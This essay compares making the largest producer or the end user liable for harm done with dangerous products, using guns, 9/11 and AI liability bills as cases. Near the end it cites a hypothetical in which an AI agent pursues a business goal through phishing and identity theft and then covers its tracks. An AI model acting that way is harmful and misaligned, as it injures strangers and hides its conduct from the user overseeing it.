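# Who should be liable for harm done with a dangerous product: the largest producer or the end user

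## The question and the economics behind it

When someone uses a product to injure another person, the victim can in principle seek payment from the user or from any of the firms that helped put the product in the user's hands. Lawyers and economists disagree about who should pay. Some would hold the largest firm involved in production liable, because it is the least likely to run out of money. Others would place liability on whoever can most directly reduce the harm, usually the end user.

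A school shooting that kills a dozen people has at least three possible defendants: the shooter, the shop that sold the gun, and the company that designed and made it. The list could also include the firm that made the ammunition or the mine that supplied the lead. All of them belong to the product chain, which is all the firms and people a product passes through, from suppliers of inputs to the end user. The dead and injured are outside this chain. They suffered third-party harm, which is injury to someone who neither bought nor used the product.

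Identifying who caused the deaths doesn't settle who should pay. The economist Ronald Coase made the general point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using an English case from the 1870s. A man rebuilt his house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, and his neighbour's chimneys began to smoke. The appeal judges decided that the neighbour had caused the nuisance by lighting fires. Coase replied that both men had caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke. Likewise, the shooter and the gun are both causes of a shooting death. Nobody thinks a murderer and a shopkeeper are equally to blame, but blame is separate from the economic question of whose behaviour would change, and by how much, if a court made them pay.

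### Strict liability and negligence

A court also needs a standard for when the chosen defendant pays. Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, while under negligence they pay only if they did not.

Strict liability and negligence have different effects even when everybody is careful, because care doesn't remove all the risk, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence can make people careful, but it gives them no reason to do less of a dangerous thing. Taxi drivers who drive carefully, for example, will still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence these drivers owe nothing, so competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the cab. Passengers then take more rides than they would if fares covered the injuries, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise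 by the expected cost of the injuries and people take fewer taxis.

This matters a lot for guns. A company that makes a non-defective gun and sells it lawfully has arguably taken reasonable care, so under negligence it would pay nothing for shootings and its prices would not reflect the harm they cause. Holding a producer liable for what its customers do therefore usually requires strict liability. According to Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2004), American courts have traditionally been unwilling to go that far. If a car's brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be able to recover from the manufacturer. If the product worked as designed, or the user meant to do harm, courts have generally rejected the claim.

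### Why strangers are the hard case

When a product injures its own buyer, the market gives manufacturers much of the incentive for safety that liability would otherwise provide. Suppose a gun lock adds $30 to the price of a gun and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. If such an accident does $1 million of damage, the lock reduces the expected damage per gun from $100 to $40. A buyer who expects that they would be the one injured in an accident should be willing to pay up to $60 for the lock, so a manufacturer can profitably sell guns with locks even if courts never make it pay for accidents.

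Hay and Spier treat injuries to buyers as a cost that well-functioning markets largely take into account by themselves. They credit this point to Hamada's *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (1976) and Landes and Posner's *A positive economic analysis of products liability* (1985). How well a market does this depends on what buyers know, which Shavell illustrates with food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty kitchen loses customers, and it doesn't matter whether the law makes restaurants pay for the harm. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a clean kitchen can't charge more for being clean, and hygiene suffers. So there is still a case for making sellers liable to their own customers when those customers can't tell which sellers are safer.

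Now suppose the gun will injure a stranger. The buyer gets no benefit from the lock and has no selfish reason to pay even a dollar for it, unless a court would make them pay for the accident. Better information doesn't help, because the buyer may know the risk exactly and still not bear it. The stranger would gladly pay for the lock, but has no contract with the buyer, the shop or the manufacturer, and can't know in advance which gun to worry about. Unless someone in the chain is liable, nobody who chooses the design or handles the gun has a financial reason to take the injury into account.

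### If bargaining were free

So somebody in the chain has to be liable, but Coase argued that under ideal conditions it doesn't matter who.

Ronald Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second another two, the third another three and the fourth another four, and crops sell for $1 a ton. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, adding a third steer costs an extra $3 in compensation, so the cattle-raiser keeps it only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs. If the cattle-raiser isn't liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three to two, so keeping the third steer means turning down $3. The third steer therefore costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, and the herd ends up the same size under both rules, although the rule changes who is richer.

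This result, which economists call the Coase theorem, also applies to the product chain. In the gun lock example, if the manufacturer is liable for injuries to strangers, it expects to pay $100 per gun without the lock. With the lock, it spends $30 and expects to pay $40, so it fits the lock and, in a competitive market, raises the price by $70. If the user is liable instead, and could pay the full $1 million, the user faces the same choice. The lock is still fitted, and the gun still costs its owner an extra $70. Firms can also divide the cost in more elaborate ways. For instance, a liable shop could require its customers to buy insurance, and the insurer could charge more to people who look dangerous.

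In its pure form, though, the theorem implies that the outcome would be the same if nobody in the chain were liable, since the victims could pay gun owners to be careful, as the farmer pays the cattle-raiser. That is absurd for shootings, because there are millions of possible victims and each would do best to let the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that "no transaction costs" has to cover perfect knowledge and the absence of any obstacle to negotiating, including the cost of shutting out freeloaders, and that nobody assumes this in practice. Coase himself disavowed the assumption as unrealistic later in his own article, according to the commentary *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*. Medema, in *Juris Prudence*, reports that Coase came to regard the attention to the theorem as a misunderstanding of his message.

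Members of the supply chain trade with each other, so if a court makes one of them pay for the harm, that member can pass on at least some of the cost through prices, contracts and insurance. The choice of defendant therefore matters to the extent that passing on the cost is expensive or impossible.

### The cheapest cost avoider

If bargaining is expensive, it makes sense for the law to put the cost on the right party from the start. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi explained how to identify that party in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* ranks the book as the most important in tort theory (the theory of civil wrongs) in fifty years. Calabresi's aim is to minimize the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them, so the law should charge the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

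Courts will often be unsure who could avoid the harm most cheaply. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on the party who can most cheaply correct a mistake by striking a deal with the real cheapest avoider. A manufacturer that sells to a few industrial customers on long contracts might fit this test well, since it can write safety terms into each contract. A manufacturer whose goods reach millions of strangers through shops would fit it much less well.

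The cheapest avoider also varies with the type of harm, even for a single product. A gun's owner decides where to keep it and who may handle it, while the manufacturer decides whether it has a lock. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, similarly write that producers of manufactured goods fix a product's main technical features, while most of the risk that distributors and operators add comes from carelessness in moving or using it. They also argue that AI developers can avoid design risks more cheaply than anyone else. So the end user isn't always the cheapest avoider, but tends to be when the harm comes from how somebody used a product that worked as intended, which is true of misuse almost by definition.

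### Defendants who cannot pay

All of this assumes that a liable party will pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when the party is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could order. The term sometimes means a person with no assets, but Shavell applies it to anyone whose assets are worth less than the harm.

Suppose a person with assets *w* may cause harm *h* with probability *p*. Society's expected loss is *p* × *h*. The person can't lose more than they own, so their expected payment is *p* times the smaller of *h* and *w*. If *w* is at least as large as *h*, the two figures match and liability works as intended. If *w* is smaller, the person ignores any harm above *w*. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000.

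If the user in the gun lock example owns only $100,000, the harm is still $1 million, but the user's expected payment falls to $10 without the lock and $4 with it. The lock would save this user $6 and costs $30, so they don't buy it, even though it would prevent $60 of expected harm. Buying the lock saves the user money only if they own more than $500,000, so someone with somewhat less than $1 million would still buy it. The user may also buy a gun they shouldn't. If the gun is worth $50 more to them than its price, they will buy it because they expect to pay only $10 in damages, even though the expected harm to strangers is $100.

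Voluntary insurance doesn't reliably fill the gap. Shavell notes that if the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to pay. Many people in that position will sensibly choose not to insure.

Negligence works somewhat better here, because a careful defendant escapes liability. Say a contractor with $30,000 could do $100,000 of damage, and a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of it from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the contractor skips it because it saves him only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500. Under negligence, he takes it because it removes his entire expected liability of $3,000. But negligence only lowers the amount of money a contractor must have at stake before he takes the precaution. With less than $20,000, he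 would skip it under either rule.

### When the two tests name different defendants

Often the cheapest cost avoider can also pay, so there is little dispute over who should be liable. If a supermarket chain's delivery van hits a pedestrian because the driver was speeding, the chain is the user, it controls its drivers, and it has the money. If the van's brakes were badly made, the manufacturer is the cheapest cost avoider and can pay.

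The school shooting is the opposite case. The shooter can prevent the deaths more easily than anyone, by not shooting, so under Calabresi's test the shooter should be liable. But for most shooters *w* is tiny next to the harm of a dozen deaths, so the threat of damages will barely deter them, and the victims' families would recover almost nothing. (The threat of prison may deter them more, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for this problem.) A large gun manufacturer could pay far more of the damages. However, as Hay and Spier observe, manufacturers typically can't control how people use their products after the sale, so the manufacturer would be paying for someone else's decision.

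Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties connected with the injurer. He expects this to reduce risk to the degree that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. An employer usually meets both conditions. A gun manufacturer has the assets but only partial control, through its designs, prices and choice of dealers. A dealer has fewer assets but sees the customer. Hay and Spier analyse a compromise in which the user pays as much as their assets allow and the producer pays the rest.

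The choice between these rules seems to turn mostly on a handful of questions, several of them empirical:

- How large is the harm compared with what users own? If a lawnmower throws a stone through a neighbour's window, the owner can pay and the judgment-proof problem hardly arises.
- How much can each party in the chain actually do to prevent the harm, and at what cost?
- If a court charges a producer, can the producer pass the incentive back to the dangerous users in particular, or does it just raise the price for everyone?
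- Can the largest firm itself pay? A big enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof.
- How will firms respond to being liable? They might make safer products, but they might also stop selling useful ones, or reorganise so that whichever company is liable owns very little.

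## The case for making the largest producer liable

In *Liability regimes for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ege Erdil (2024) argues briefly for the largest-producer rule, under which the biggest firm involved in making a product pays for harm done with it. His argument, which is mostly about guns rather than AI, combines Coase's work on bargaining with Shavell's on judgment-proof defendants, who can't pay in full for the harm they cause.

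### Passing the cost down the chain

Suppose a court makes gun shops liable for shootings by their customers. If the shops require customers to carry insurance, insurers will charge dangerous people much more or refuse to cover them. Everyone else will pay a little extra, because anyone might turn violent. So making the shop liable can still deter individuals.

Passing the cost from users to the producer is much harder, because most school shooters could not pay a damages award and have little financial reason to buy a safer gun or insurance.

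Erdil argues that leaving users liable and requiring them to insure would not be enough, because anyone who ignored the insurance law would be as judgment-proof as before. Insurers would have the money to pay victims and a motive to turn away dangerous customers, but a shooter might steal the gun, and a thief won't buy a policy. A shop that owes nothing for shootings will also guard its guns only about as well as a laptop shop guards its laptops. The Smoking Gun, a campaign site critical of the gun industry, describes a single pistol, stolen from a poorly secured shop, that was used in 27 shootings over 19 months.

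The theft example supports holding the shop liable, because the shop controls the locks and alarms. The argument for holding the manufacturer liable is again about money. If a court valued each death at $10 million, a dozen deaths would cost $120 million, and very few gun shops have that much. Erdil would therefore hold the largest company involved liable, since it has plenty of cash and a reputation to lose. That company can then use its contracts to pass some of the cost back down the chain, perhaps by supplying only shops that lock up their stock.

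Erdil proposes making the largest producer liable only for technologies with which users could do far more harm than they could pay for. He wants liability to rest on as large a base as possible, and holding the largest producer liable is the simplest way to do that. The law could also hold all the producers in an industry liable together, which would stop a firm from escaping liability by splitting up. A proposal of this kind for AI, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would give each company a financial reason to monitor its rivals' safety.

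For other products, Erdil would hold liable whoever can most directly reduce the risk, usually the end user, because this saves the expense of passing the cost along. For example, a lawnmower manufacturer wouldn't pay if a user broke a neighbour's window with the mower. He accepts that the largest-producer rule favours big companies and would tend to concentrate the market.

Users of dangerous products can do far more harm than they can pay for. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel room fired on an outdoor concert, killing at least 58 people and injuring more than 850. According to CTV News' *Slain Vegas shooting victims' kin to split shooter's estate*, he left $1.4 million. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, and its insurers settled with the victims for $800 million. The gunman's estate would have covered less than 0.2% of that, and he was probably much richer than most mass shooters.

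MGM Resorts' $800 million settlement with victims of the Las Vegas shooting illustrates how a large company can raise a sum that no ordinary individual could. MGM paid only $49 million of it, and its insurers paid the other $751 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). The case doesn't establish who ought to pay, because MGM ran a hotel rather than making guns and had disputed that it was liable.

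### A worked example

Suppose a million people use a product, each has $50,000 in assets, and every year one of them misuses it and does $20 million of damage to strangers. If the user is liable, the victims can collect at most $50,000, or 0.25% of their loss. If the producer is liable, they can collect the full $20 million, and the producer adds $20 to what each user pays per year.

Now suppose a safeguard costs $5 per user per year and halves the chance of misuse. Fitting it for everyone costs $5 million a year and prevents $10 million of damage. A liable producer would fit it, because it saves $10 per user in damages, and the extra charge would fall from $20 to $15. A liable user has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of 5 cents a year. The safeguard would save them 2.5 cents, so they would not buy it unless they had at least $10 million to lose.

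Producer liability also reduces low-value use, as strict liability does for taxi rides. Someone who values the product at just $10 more than it costs to make will buy it if users are liable, but not if the producer is liable and adds $15 to the price.

However, the one customer who will misuse the product pays the same $15 as the other 999,999, and $15 won't deter someone planning $20 million of damage. To do better, the producer has to tell its customers apart. Suppose no safeguard has been fitted yet, and a background check could show that the misuser will come from a particular group of 10,000 people. Selling to each of them would then cost the producer an expected $2,000, so it would charge them $2,000 more or turn them away, and everyone else would pay nothing extra. If users were liable, each member of that group would expect to pay only $5, and the producer would have no financial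 reason to run the check. The case for making the producer liable is therefore much stronger when a safeguard or a useful check exists than when the product has no known fix and is sold anonymously.

The example also shows why Erdil prefers the *largest* producer. A firm serving all million users collects $20 million a year for damages and pays out the same amount. A firm with 10,000 users collects $200,000 a year and faces a $20 million claim about once a century, which would bankrupt it unless it had insurance.

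### Misuse as a design problem

Eight months before Erdil's post, John Wentworth (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. He was answering a commenter who thought it wasn't a manufacturer's job to make cars, ladders or knives robust to misuse. He said he would once have agreed.

Wentworth's first principle is that user errors are often design problems. He tells a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52 bomber, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident as they came in to land. Blaming the pilots didn't help much, but putting a rubber wheel on the landing gear lever did. More generally, if enough people use a product, some will be careless or foolish and some will mean harm. Wentworth thinks this will happen even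 if users are liable.

His second principle is that liability, unlike a ban, lets a harmful activity continue if it can pay for the damage it does. Sparks from steam trains can set fire to crops, but the trains may be worth more than the crops they burn. A liable railway can pay the farmers, raise its fares and keep running. If it still can't cover the damage, Wentworth thinks it should close, because the trains were destroying more than they created.

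The third principle is Calabresi's test, that liability should usually go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Wentworth combines it with the first principle. Being careful once may take little effort, but getting millions of people to be careful every time is close to impossible, so only the designer can realistically prevent misuse across all users.

Wentworth's claim is much broader than Erdil's. Erdil accepts that the user is usually in the best position to prevent the harm, but would hold the producer liable because the user can't pay. Wentworth thinks the producer is also in the best position to prevent the harm, so his rule would cover ordinary car crashes. Carmakers would become their customers' insurers and would charge safer drivers less. He expects that under this rule they would have adopted seatbelts and airbags sooner and would now invest in things like sensors that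 detect alcohol near the driver's seat.

A commenter called Dweomite predicted that making Adobe liable for fake driving licences would ruin graphics programs forever. Wentworth thinks Adobe would charge slightly more for Photoshop and try to make it recognise and block pictures of licences. If users hated the blocking enough, Adobe could drop it and charge them for the extra liability.

This only works if damages match the harm. Wentworth therefore opposes punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to make a company change its behaviour. He argues that a large enough penalty amounts to a ban. He might make an exception for harms that are common but rarely lead to a claim. One commenter thought this exception would cover a great deal, because companies fight claims and most victims can't afford to sue. Without extra damages, the commenter said, firms might pay for only 10% or even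 1% of the harm they do.

His main historical evidence is workers' compensation, which he takes from Jason Crawford's essay on factory safety. About 150 years ago, workers mostly bore the cost of their own injuries and often resisted safety measures. Workers' compensation made employers pay a fixed sum for each type of injury, regardless of fault, and in exchange workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers put safety devices on heavy machinery and pressed workers to use them, and accident rates fell. This is decent evidence that making whoever designs the setting liable can reduce accidents, even when the injured people could have been more careful. But an employer supervises its workers every day, whereas a manufacturer never meets most of its users. A commenter also pointed out that the system excludes wilful misconduct.

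### Users who mean harm

The same commenter argued that Wentworth had blurred the difference between carelessness and malice. A design change that prevents mistakes is made once and spares every user the effort of constant care, so it is often well worth making. Users can refrain from malice without effort, whereas the designer has to defeat an intelligent opponent who can study the finished product and react to it. Wentworth's own third principle therefore implies that the malicious user should be liable. The commenter added that malicious damage has practically no upper limit, so one extreme event could bankrupt a company whose product does more good than harm on average.

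In response, Wentworth changed his proposal. The manufacturer or seller would still be liable to the victims for all the harm, but could sue anyone who had caused it on purpose. The culprit would end up paying for small harms. After a shooting spree, the gun's manufacturer or seller would bear most of the damages, since the shooter couldn't pay them. Wentworth thought this sensible because a company selling something so dangerous ought to know its customers and insure the public against them.

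This is close to residual producer liability, in which the user pays what they can and the producer pays the rest. The main difference is that the company, rather than the victims, has to pursue the culprit for money. When the user is malicious, Wentworth's case depends less on the point about design and mostly on Erdil's reason for charging producers, which is that the shooter can't pay.

How much a manufacturer can do to prevent deliberate misuse depends on the product. A reinforced cockpit door keeps out hijackers as well as passengers who wander in by mistake, but a kitchen knife that can't stab anyone probably can't cut much food. Another commenter made this point about chainsaws, because the engine can't detect what the saw is cutting.

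A side effect of Wentworth's revised rule is that manufacturers should charge wealthier customers less. A commenter pointed out that if Bill Gates murdered people with a chainsaw, the manufacturer could recover the damages from him, but it couldn't if an ordinary customer did the same. In the worked example without the safeguard, the producer has an expected loss of $19.95 on a user with $50,000 and none on a user with $20 million. The poorer customer costs more to serve, but many people would object to prices based on wealth.

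The original critic also doubted that the manufacturer should be the next to pay when the culprit can't. Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm most cheaply. Putting an heirloom in a vault costs less than inventing a backpack that can't carry stolen heirlooms. And if the thief wore shoes, it isn't obvious why the backpack company should pay and the shoe company shouldn't. This objection seems good for theft but is weaker for shootings, where the victims can do very little to prevent the harm and most of the other products involved are harmless.

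### Boeing and the 9/11 attacks

One commenter asked whether Wentworth's policy implied that the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing, since the hijackers used its aeroplanes. Somebody replied that it wouldn't have, because about 3,000 people died, and at $150,000 each, a typical life insurance payout, Boeing would have owed roughly half a billion dollars. But American juries award far more. Another commenter cited a case in which a jury ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay 22 women $550 million in compensation, or $25 million each, before punitive damages. At half that rate, the 9/11 deaths alone come to $37.5 billion, which the commenter put at about Boeing's stock market value in 2001. There were also some 6,000 injuries and perhaps $16 billion of damage to businesses' property.

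Wentworth answered that aeroplanes create vastly more value than the attacks destroyed, so it would be strange if this liability put their manufacturers out of business. He asked critics to imagine a world that had always had the rule, in which Boeing charged more for its planes and carried insurance. A rough calculation supports him. If an attack on this scale happened once every 30 years and American airlines carried 600 million passengers a year, covering the $54 billion would add about $3 to each ticket. The industry could afford that, although Boeing alone, with nothing set aside, might well have gone out of business.

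The critics had a better argument about what the higher prices would achieve. A manufacturer keeps only a small part of the value of what it makes. Most of the benefit of air travel, for example, goes to passengers. An aircraft maker can collect more of that value by raising prices, but then people fly less. Whether that is good depends on whether the harm falls along with sales.

Making car manufacturers liable for deaths reduces them by raising the price of cars. If each $20,000 car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and the manufacturer owes $10 million per death, the price rises by $1,000, people buy fewer cars, and fewer people die. But if the number of terrorist attacks depends on how many extremists are angry with the United States, making airlines liable raises ticket prices and reduces the number of flights without reducing attacks. So for deliberate attacks, the case for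 charging the producer depends heavily on whether it can help prevent them, for example by fitting a stronger door or refusing a dangerous customer.

The same critic also doubted that courts would keep damages proportionate. They thought a company liable for 9/11 would have had to pay whatever sum would destroy it, and that more insurance would just have led to larger awards. Wentworth suggested a fixed payment for each type of injury, as in workers' compensation. That would probably help limit runaway awards, but it wouldn't solve the problem of passengers who stop flying.

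### Guns stolen after the sale

In Erdil's example the shooter steals the gun from the shop, but his readers objected that a shooter could also steal it from the person who bought it, and a shop can't prevent a burglary at a customer's house. Most gun thefts are from owners rather than shops. Giffords, an American gun-control organisation, counts more than 10,000 firearms reported lost or stolen from licensed dealers in 2025, whereas thieves take hundreds of thousands of guns a year in total.

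Erdil replied that the shop would be liable for any harm done with a gun it had sold, whoever fired it. If the risk of theft were high enough, shops would refuse customers who seemed likely to let their guns be stolen. He thinks the risk from a buyer with a safe background is small in practice, so the shop would charge that buyer somewhat more. But a shop selling nuclear bombs would require every buyer to meet very high safety standards.

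A critic answered that anti-discrimination law stops shops from choosing customers by traits such as race. Someone in the same discussion replied that insurers already price risk fairly well using information the law allows, such as credit scores. That may be right, although a credit score seems a poor guide to whether somebody leaves a pistol in an unlocked car. If the shop only raises its prices, fewer people buy guns, but buyers have no new reason to lock up their guns.

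The law could hold the careless owner liable instead. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, describes two California decisions that it thinks move in this direction. In both cases, a federal agent parked in San Francisco and left a pistol in the car, and within a month somebody had stolen the gun and used it in a killing. The owner can prevent this kind of theft far more easily than the shop can. But the owner may not have enough money to pay for a death, which is the problem Erdil started with.

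### A damage threshold

Erdil thinks people who disagree about liability for AI mostly disagree about how much harm AI could do, so he wanted them to argue about that first. A commenter suggested that the law could prepare for both large and small harms by making companies pay for those above some threshold, such as $500 million, and applying the usual rules below it. The commenter admitted to making the number up, and expected lawsuits over whether damage reached the threshold or whether one big harm was really several small ones.

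The figure was probably a joke about a bill then before California's legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill's definition of "critical harm" included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The definition counted damage from several related incidents together, which addresses part of the commenter's worry but leaves the meaning of "related" open to dispute.

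By Erdil's reasoning, a $500 million threshold is far too high. The $20 million misuse in the worked example falls well below it, so the user would be liable and the victims would get $50,000. The judgment-proof problem begins once the harm exceeds what the user can pay, which for most people is well under $1 million.

A sharp threshold also distorts incentives. A company that could reduce a possible disaster from $600 million to $400 million would avoid $600 million in liability by preventing $200 million of harm, while a company that could reduce one from $400 million to $100 million would save nothing. Making the producer pay only the part that the user can't afford avoids this jump in liability.

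Lawmakers have so far used thresholds of this sort mostly to decide when AI developers must take precautions. California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, defines catastrophic risk in terms of 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and assess these risks, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists civil penalties for violations.

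SB 3444, an Illinois bill supported by OpenAI, used a threshold for liability, but in the opposite way to the commenter's idea. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), it would protect developers from liability when their AI caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, and they would lose the protection if they had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called it "pretty indefensible".

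Erdil's reasoning supports Weil, because the bill would excuse the company in exactly the cases where the user could not pay. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires the leading AI companies to have outsiders audit their safety plans every year, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

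## The case for making the end user liable

Erdil's exception for lawnmowers covers most of what people own, including ladders, hedge trimmers and barbecues. The user can usually pay for any damage these products cause and is normally the cheapest cost avoider.

Somebody burning garden waste knows how dry the grass is and how close the neighbour's fence stands, and can put the fire out within a minute if the wind picks up. The company that made their lighter knows none of this, and will hear about the fire months later, if at all. It could print a warning or change the lighter, but it has to choose one design for every user.

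A liable user also doesn't need a deal with anyone before taking care, whereas a liable producer has to pass the incentive on, and prices do this badly. A manufacturer collects its surcharge once, at the sale. Someone who mows a small lawn once a fortnight pays the same as a gardener who runs the same mower all day beside parked cars, and neither of them gets any money back by mowing less or clearing the stones first. (A producer that bills by the hour, as some software companies do, has less of this problem.)

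Wentworth's critic pointed out that the gap in costs is much wider when the user means harm, because wrongdoers adapt. Suppose a graphics company builds a filter that stops 90% of attempts to forge documents with its program. If two-thirds of the blocked forgers switch to a rival's program, the filter prevents only 30% of the forgeries, and every honest customer pays for it. Making all graphics companies liable would help, but forgers could still use old copies. A forger who expects to pay for the damage gains nothing by switching programs.

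### A $2,000 accident

Suppose a tool has a 2% chance of doing $2,000 of damage to a neighbour's property, an amount its user could pay. The expected damage is $40. A check that takes $10 of the user's time would halve the risk, and a design change that costs the producer $50 would remove it.

If the user is liable, doing nothing costs them $40 and a redesigned tool costs $50 extra. The check costs $10 and leaves $20 of expected damage, for a total of $30, so they do the check.

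If the producer is liable instead and can't see whether the user does the check, the user gains nothing from it and skips it. The producer keeps the old design, because the redesign costs $50 and expected damages are $40, and adds $40 to the price. The user ends up $10 worse off than if they had been liable, and accidents happen twice as often.

The $10 loss arises because the producer can't see whether users do the check. If the tool recorded each check, the producer could give $15 back to users who did it, and the total would return to $30. Cheap sensors have made this easier, although customers may dislike being watched.

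As with the gun lock, the user doesn't need enough money to cover the whole loss. Anyone with more than $1,000 would do the check. Hay and Spier prove a general version of the result for users who can pay in full, if buyers can see how safe a product is.

That proviso matters if the redesign costs $25 instead of $50, which makes it the cheapest solution. A liable user would pay $25 extra for the safer tool, since the alternative costs them $30. But if buyers can't tell the safer tool from the ordinary one, the producer can't charge more for it and won't make it. Users will then keep checking at a total cost of $30, whereas a liable producer would have made the change for $25. User liability therefore does badly when the producer's care is hidden, just as producer liability does when the user's care is hidden.

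### Prison for people who cannot pay

Damages barely deter someone with no money, but prison might. Shavell explained in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) that prisons are needed mainly because the fine required to deter a crime can exceed everything the offender owns.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, uses murder to illustrate what would happen if money were the only punishment. The median wealth of Americans under 35 was about $9,000, and about 42% of reported murders led to a prison sentence, so a typical young murderer would expect to lose at most 42% of $9,000, or $3,780. Shavell supposes that the murder rate would rise sharply, because a killing is probably worth more than that to a great many potential murderers.

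Prison is expensive, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another, so Shavell would take all of an offender's money before imposing any prison time. If somebody with $30,000 faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison, a $30,000 fine and perhaps one year would deter them equally well at a lower cost to society. By the same reasoning, users would pay damages as far as their assets allowed, and the threat of prison would provide the rest of the deterrence.

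Criminal law also allows courts to punish people before anyone gets hurt. A court can imprison someone who shoots at a person and misses, while nobody can claim damages until there is a victim. For products that could kill many people at once, this seems like a big advantage over any form of civil liability, including liability for producers.

However, a prison sentence pays the victims nothing, and it may not deter the people who want to do the most damage. The Las Vegas gunman killed himself, and the 9/11 hijackers planned to die. Shavell accepts that no sanction will deter some people. He still sees a case for imprisoning them so they can't offend again, but that doesn't help if they die in the attack.

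Offenders who are hard to trace are also a problem, because the sentence has to rise as the chance of capture falls. If two years is right when capture is certain, Shavell's rule gives six years when the chance is one in three. At one in fifty it gives 100 years, which nobody can serve. By his figures, only about 8% of reported thefts led to a prison or jail sentence. A hacker in a country that won't extradite them may face no real chance of prison, however long the sentence.

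So criminal law provides much of the missing deterrence for ordinary criminals who expect to live and could be caught. User liability does little to deter people who are suicidal, untraceable or beyond the court's reach, even with the threat of prison, and Erdil's argument for charging somebody else is strongest in those cases.

### Settling liability by contract

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2025, Dean Ball complains that American tort law encourages people to sue the wealthiest company that could plausibly have caused the harm, even if someone else is more obviously to blame. If the driver who hits you has no insurance or assets, for example, you have an incentive to sue the carmaker over something in the car's design that might have made the crash worse. Erdil would choose the wealthy defendant on purpose, at least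 for very dangerous products, but Ball thinks the result is a casino in which a few plaintiffs win big and most people with legitimate claims get nothing.

Ball's alternative, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, relies mostly on contracts. Software companies already disclaim all liability in the terms that customers accept, so customers bear most of the losses. Ball doubts that courts will let AI developers do this for much longer, and he isn't sure they should.

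He suggests that AI systems could negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that depend on the risk. An AI company might promise to cover millions of dollars of losses for a business automating routine work, but it would take on a much smaller share of the risk for a hospital than for a florist. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about how they trained and tested their models. In return for taking part, AI companies would get a shield against tort claims.

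For the two parties who sign, this looks a lot like Coase's ideal of bargaining with low transaction costs. A hospital that can easily check the AI's output should be willing to accept liability for mistakes in exchange for a lower price. Ball doesn't claim that contracts would deal with catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while using AI for research. He also doubts that liability alone does much to prevent disasters of this size, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

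A commenter on Ball's essay replied that injured strangers signed no contract, and that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what a court would award them without one. Someone therefore has to decide who is liable to strangers before any bargaining can start.

Ball answered on Hyperdimensional that AI safety advocates talk about little except third-party harm, and that contracts can help with some of it. He had already suggested contract terms that compensate third parties. Another commenter was happy for contract law to handle harm to users, but thought this still left out harm that the user couldn't have foreseen and misuse by users who can't pay.

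The commenters seem to be right about strangers. When two parties decide how much a third will get, both save money by keeping the figure low. Suppose in the $2,000 example the contract gave an injured neighbour $500 and the shield blocked any further claim. The check would then cost the user $10 and save them $5 in expected payments, so they would skip it. Lawmakers could require contracts to cover the full $2,000, but then the statute would be protecting the neighbour and the contract would only determine which signatory pays.

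Courts once had a rule with a similar effect. In the 19th century, people hurt by a product could generally recover damages from the seller only if they had a contract with it, according to Lawfare. *MacPherson v. Buick* ended this limit in the early 20th century.

Harm that the user can't foresee is a problem for user liability as well as for contracts. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks. A user taking reasonable care would neither prevent nor detect this, so the user is hardly the cheapest cost avoider. Weil would make the developer pay if neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended or could have foreseen the wrongdoing.

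### Who should pay when AI makes things up

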